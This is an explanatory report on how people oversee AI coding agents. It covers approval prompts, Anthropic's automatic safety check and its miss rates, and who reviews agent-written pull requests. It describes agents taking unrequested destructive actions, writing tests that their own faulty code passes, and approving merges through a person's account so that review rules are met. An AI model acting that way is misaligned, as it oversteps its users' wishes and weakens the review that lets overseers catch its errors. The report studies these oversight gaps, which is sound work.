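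Surveys support both readings to some extent. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. They mostly step in because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and less often because it is about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

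People catch a coding agent's mistakes best when something visibly goes wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code failed the available checks, and participants readily noticed the failures. In two others, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants found and fixed only 28 of these 71 defects, even though they had no time limit and knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

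A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the defects varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

The experiment involved faulty code, not dangerous commands, but the same limit should apply. A user can stop an agent they see struggling with the wrong file, but a command that deletes the wrong folder may finish before anyone reacts, and the screen may show no sign of failure. As Anthropic suggests, experienced users have probably shifted from approving steps to watching for trouble. For irreversible actions, this still means less review, because users can object only after the action.

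### An automatic check becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans would start in "auto mode" instead of requiring approval for each action. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode has since become the default for terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code, although users can still switch to manual approval.

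Anthropic tested the check on the commands that its 1,053 testers had seen. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers had stopped 143, and the check blocked all but six of those. Requiring a tester's approval as well would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

The check did worse in an earlier test that Anthropic reported in March, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample includes dangerous actions that a person did catch. Anthropic conceded that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

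Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work, and because a model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they are a poor guide to how often either mode leads to harm in general.

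Simon Willison, who had tried to reproduce Schwartz's fake cases in 2023, found the basic argument convincing. Willison (2026) wrote that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would clearly not make them safe. He also noted that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its resistance to deliberate attacks. His caution is reasonable, but the case for the change only requires the check to do better than the people it replaces. Even at the 17% miss rate from March, a person would have to catch 83% of dangerous actions to match it, and neither Anthropic's testers nor Yan's participants came close to that.

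The change does remove the programmer from most individual decisions. A programmer in auto mode may request a result, approve a plan and look at the finished code without seeing any of the commands in between. Few developers seem likely to review those commands later, since only 20% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what agents do.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use. This fits the formula for when checking is worthwhile, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless they review much more carefully when the stakes are high. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1% said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. But Wu and colleagues found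 that 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. High stakes had evidently not made these developers careful about approvals, though they may also use agents more heavily and face more prompts.

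## Who reviews AI-written code before it is merged

A programmer who let a coding agent run without approving each step, or who accepted code intending to check it later, can still review the code before it joins the project. The last chance to do so is usually the pull request. On GitHub, the website that hosts the projects in most of the studies below, people can comment on a pull request, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it into the main code. The reviewer may be the person who asked the agent for the code, a colleague or another AI system, or there may be no reviewer.

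### Distrust without checking

Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report. It found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code and that 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). If the same people answered both questions, at least 48% neither fully trust the code nor always check it (96 + 52 − 100 = 48).

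Developers who don't always check AI code aren't necessarily careless. Many wouldn't fully trust their own code either, and they may still check some of what AI writes. Of the respondents, 88% use AI for prototypes, where mistakes do little harm, but 58% also use it for business-critical services, and the published figures don't show which code goes unchecked. The survey also suggests one reason to skip the check, since 38% think AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's. Sonar has an interest in the result, and its summary of the survey promotes its own product.

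### How many pull requests get a human reviewer

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents wrote for popular GitHub projects.

| Who left a review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| Only AI systems | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI systems | 4,034 | 12.0% |
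| Only people | 1,316 | 3.9% |

By these counts, 12,975 pull requests (38.6%) had some recorded review and 5,350 (15.9%) had a human reviewer. The mixed reviews made up 31.1% of all reviewed pull requests, as the paper's table shows. The paper's text gives 40.34%, which is wrong because it would make the three kinds of review add up to 109%.

As Duma and colleagues point out, people may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment, and the study counts those cases as unreviewed. It also doesn't separate merged pull requests from unmerged ones, so 61.4% isn't the share of merged AI code that went unreviewed. But some of the human comments were hardly reviews. About 28% were instructions to an AI agent and 7% concerned other automated tools. The remainder included remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

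The low share of pull requests reviewed by people seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. In projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' pull requests with people's, people helped review 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of other people's. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, about 10% of which had a human reviewer.

The figures are also old, because the dataset covers roughly the first seven months of 2025 and habits have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 projects until February 2026. The share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests that people wrote. This is good evidence that projects no longer routinely merge agents' work unseen. However,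 the study counts a pull request as reviewed even if the only person who commented on it was the one who had run the agent.

### When the requester is the only reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The figures below are averages across projects for the whole period, so they include the early months when many agent pull requests got no review.

| People in the review | Agent's pull request | Person's pull request |
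|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agents' pull requests get more independent review than people's if the agent counts as the author, but less if the person who ran it does. In the first case, that person counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had one, compared with 48.0% of people's. In the second, that person is reviewing their own work, and the agents' figure drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

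Programmers who ask an agent for code can probably check the code independently, but not their own request. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete accounts that nobody has used for a year, forgetting that some customers log in only to file their taxes. If the agent's code deleted accounts after a month instead, the programmer could well notice. But if the code does exactly what the programmer asked, it will look right to them, and a colleague has a better chance of seeing the problem. Manji (2026) notes in *Who Approved This?* that when GitHub's own coding agent writes the code, the requester's approval does not count towards the reviews that a project requires.

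In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida (2026) also found that one person usually handles the whole process. In 19,488 of 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 (77%, although the paper gives 78.9%), the same person reviewed the work and committed code to it. In another 2,476, one person reviewed the agent's work and nobody else changed it.

These figures are better evidence of who was in charge than of who read the code. Raida used the same collection of pull requests as Duma and colleagues, who found a human review in only 5,350 of the full 33,596. Most of Raida's reviewers therefore can't have left a review comment. Raida probably counted them as reviewers because they merged or closed the pull request, which someone can do without reading it.

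In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida said that small teams mostly relied on one reviewer even when they had more than 30 agent pull requests. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. Despite the similar merge rates, a second reviewer may still help by finding errors that the author fixes before the merge. Single reviewers also handled mostly new features while larger groups handled mostly fixes, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

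### Merging without changes

Reviewers who find mistakes will probably change the code or ask for changes at least some of the time. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in its first two months, early in 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the merged ones went in unmodified. The same developers also wrote comparable pull requests without an agent, and 58.5% of the merged ones went in unmodified. Merging unchanged code is therefore ordinary, and on its own it is poor evidence that reviewers were careless.

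*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a higher share, with no exchange of feedback and no changes by a reviewer in 288 (79.1%) of the 364 merged agent pull requests that researchers inspected by hand. People visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but in only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. A difference in care is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Codex users may have corrected the agent in its own window before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

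In *AI builds, We Analyze*, Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026) looked at 387 agent pull requests that changed build files, the scripts that assemble a program from its parts. Projects merged 238 of them (61%), mostly as soon as the automated checks had passed and without human edits. A scanning tool found that the agents had introduced 364 quality problems in 66 of the 945 files, including five cases of passwords or similar credentials written into the file. Ghammam and Almukhtar don't report how many of these problems were in the merged pull requests, so we don't know how many the reviewers missed.

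### Approvals submitted by an agent

GitHub records which account approved a change, but an agent may be using that account. Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team, required someone other than the author to approve each pull request. Its technical lead, Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions through a personal GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code met the approval rule, excluding routine bot updates. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. An agent had also visibly worked on the code in 57 of those 71, although GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

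Manji personally decided on some of the 71 changes and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. The other 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but those don't guarantee that a person read the code either. One engineer used AI agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and made the decision. The engineer reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

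The same engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a particular figure. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they compared the code with something outside it. One ran a new test five times on a local machine, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the project's automated run. The other tried boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often break. They said that only reading the changes, or confirming what the automated checks already showed, had added little. This evidence comes from two people at one company answering questions from their technical lead, but their examples are specific, and Manji found some of them in the project's records.

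### More code than people can check

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says that the company's code output per engineer tripled in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Customers told Anthropic that many of their pull requests were skimmed rather than read carefully.

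Better AI does not necessarily make up for the extra volume. If N is the number of outputs, p the share that are wrong, k the share that someone checks and d the chance that a check catches an error, the number of errors that get through is

N × p × (1 − k × d).

The table compares two invented days.

| | Fewer outputs | More outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 4% | 1% |
| Checked | 80% | 20% |
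| Errors caught when checked | 80% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 1.44 | 8.4 |

On the second day the AI is four times as reliable and the reviewer does 200 checks instead of 80, but nearly six times as many errors get through. Even if the reviewer checked all 1,000 outputs, 2 errors would get through, which is more than on the first day.

On the second day, the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 1.44% to 0.84%, and ten times as much work gets done. That may be a much better result if each error takes an hour to repair, but if one error can expose a hospital's records, the total number of undetected errors matters more than the share. The example assumes that the reviewer picks outputs at random. If the reviewer can recognise risky changes and the 200 checks cover 6 of the 10 errors, 5.2 get through instead of 8.4.

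Reviewers may also become less thorough as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth of their experience to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The rise in approvals was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews.

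Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests better than justified trust does, because approvals rose most among reviewers whose comments fell most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers comment less when there are fewer faults. Their stronger evidence is that approvals tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If better agents were the cause, approvals should have risen for new and experienced reviewers alike. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approvals of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. Some habituation seems likely, but its size is unknown. It is also compatible with the trend that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more pull requests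 can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

Some people at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work. A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If people don't understand a quarter of what they contribute, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If the share is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. The audits would test understanding rather than correctness, but they would give people who request code from an AI a reason to read it before they merge it.

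### Who wrote the extra comments?

Anthropic responded to the bottleneck with Code Review, a product in which several AI agents look for bugs in each pull request. The share of the company's pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it started using the product.

Anthropic doesn't report who wrote the added comments, but the agents almost certainly wrote most of them, because they run on nearly every pull request and post their findings there. If people still commented on 16% of pull requests, the other 38 percentage points came from agents alone. People could even have started to comment less, and the total would not show it. So the increase is evidence of more review, but not of more human review.

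If the number of pull requests tripled along with the code, from 100 to 300, the number without substantive comments would rise from 84 to 138, even at the new, lower rate.

The agents' comments can still be valuable. In one case, the agents warned that a one-line change would stop users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem on their own. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests few false alarms, if engineers consistently marked them, but the figure doesn't cover bugs that the agents missed.

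Anthropic's agents don't approve pull requests, because Anthropic considers approval "still a human call". The agents find nothing in 69% of pull requests under 50 lines, and someone who takes that as proof that the code is fine will approve it unread. A chatbot user in Warren and colleagues' study similarly thought a high confidence score meant she didn't need to check. Manji reports that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires, so some projects may not need a human's approval.

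### Passing the check to a colleague

When a requester opens a pull request without checking it, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for, whether anybody has tested it and who will maintain it, even though the prompt may have taken only a few minutes to write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) calls this missing groundwork "reviewability debt". The 239 practitioners surveyed wanted a person who had kept the change small, could explain and test it, and would answer for it later, but they did not reject AI-written pull requests as such. Without such a person, the requester may count on the reviewer to find mistakes while the reviewer assumes that the requester has already looked, much as four of the five lawyers in Lexos left the citations to the fifth.

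Some projects now make the requester accountable. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement. That is about 87 projects, or fewer than 9%. Such a policy creates a duty, as Rule 11 does for lawyers, but maintainers can't easily tell whether a contributor has read the code.

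Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 61.1% of 239 practitioners require more evidence for it. When doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for one written by a person. Reviewers may not be stricter in practice, though. In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe, 385 developers judged code labelled as human-written or AI-written, and the label made no detectable difference to what they accepted. They accepted more incorrect code when it was more complex.

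Records of real reviews fit the survey better. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests that the same maintainers handled. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Worse work by the agents may explain some of this gap, but it can't explain all of it in the project crewAI. An agent's proposal to delete two lines of code stalled there without approval. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and a colleague approved it within seven minutes. The agent's proposal got stricter treatment but not better checking, since the code was the same. It may have stalled because no person was pressing for an answer.

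*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a study of 278,790 review conversations, also found 11.8% more rounds of exchange when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed a person's. Reviews of people's code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about one extra round in every five conversations. Some of the extra rounds come from AI agents replying to reviewers, not from additional human scrutiny.

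### Errors that tests catch

Tests can stop an error without anyone reading the code. Many projects run them automatically on every pull request and block the merge if any test fails. Suppose tests catch 7 of the 10 errors in the day's 1,000 outputs. The same human checks would then let through about 2.5 errors instead of 8.4.

That estimate is slightly optimistic because errors that pass the tests are harder to see. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers resolved only 39% of such defects. At that rate, about 2.8 errors would get through. To do as well without tests, the reviewer would have to check about 900 of the 1,000 outputs. For errors a test can detect, a good test is therefore likely to help more than asking people to read faster.

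However, a test catches a mistake only if it doesn't repeat it, and agents increasingly write tests as well as code. In a sample of merged pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues found that 18.8% of those made with Claude Code added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. An agent that has misunderstood a task can write a test that its wrong code passes, much as ChatGPT confirmed that *Varghese*, a case it had invented, was real.

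People also seem least likely to read changes to tests. Among projects that merged some work without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Leaving tests unreviewed is risky if the project relies on them to catch errors in code that nobody reads. Otherwise, it seems a sensible way to save time, since a faulty test can't break the product directly.
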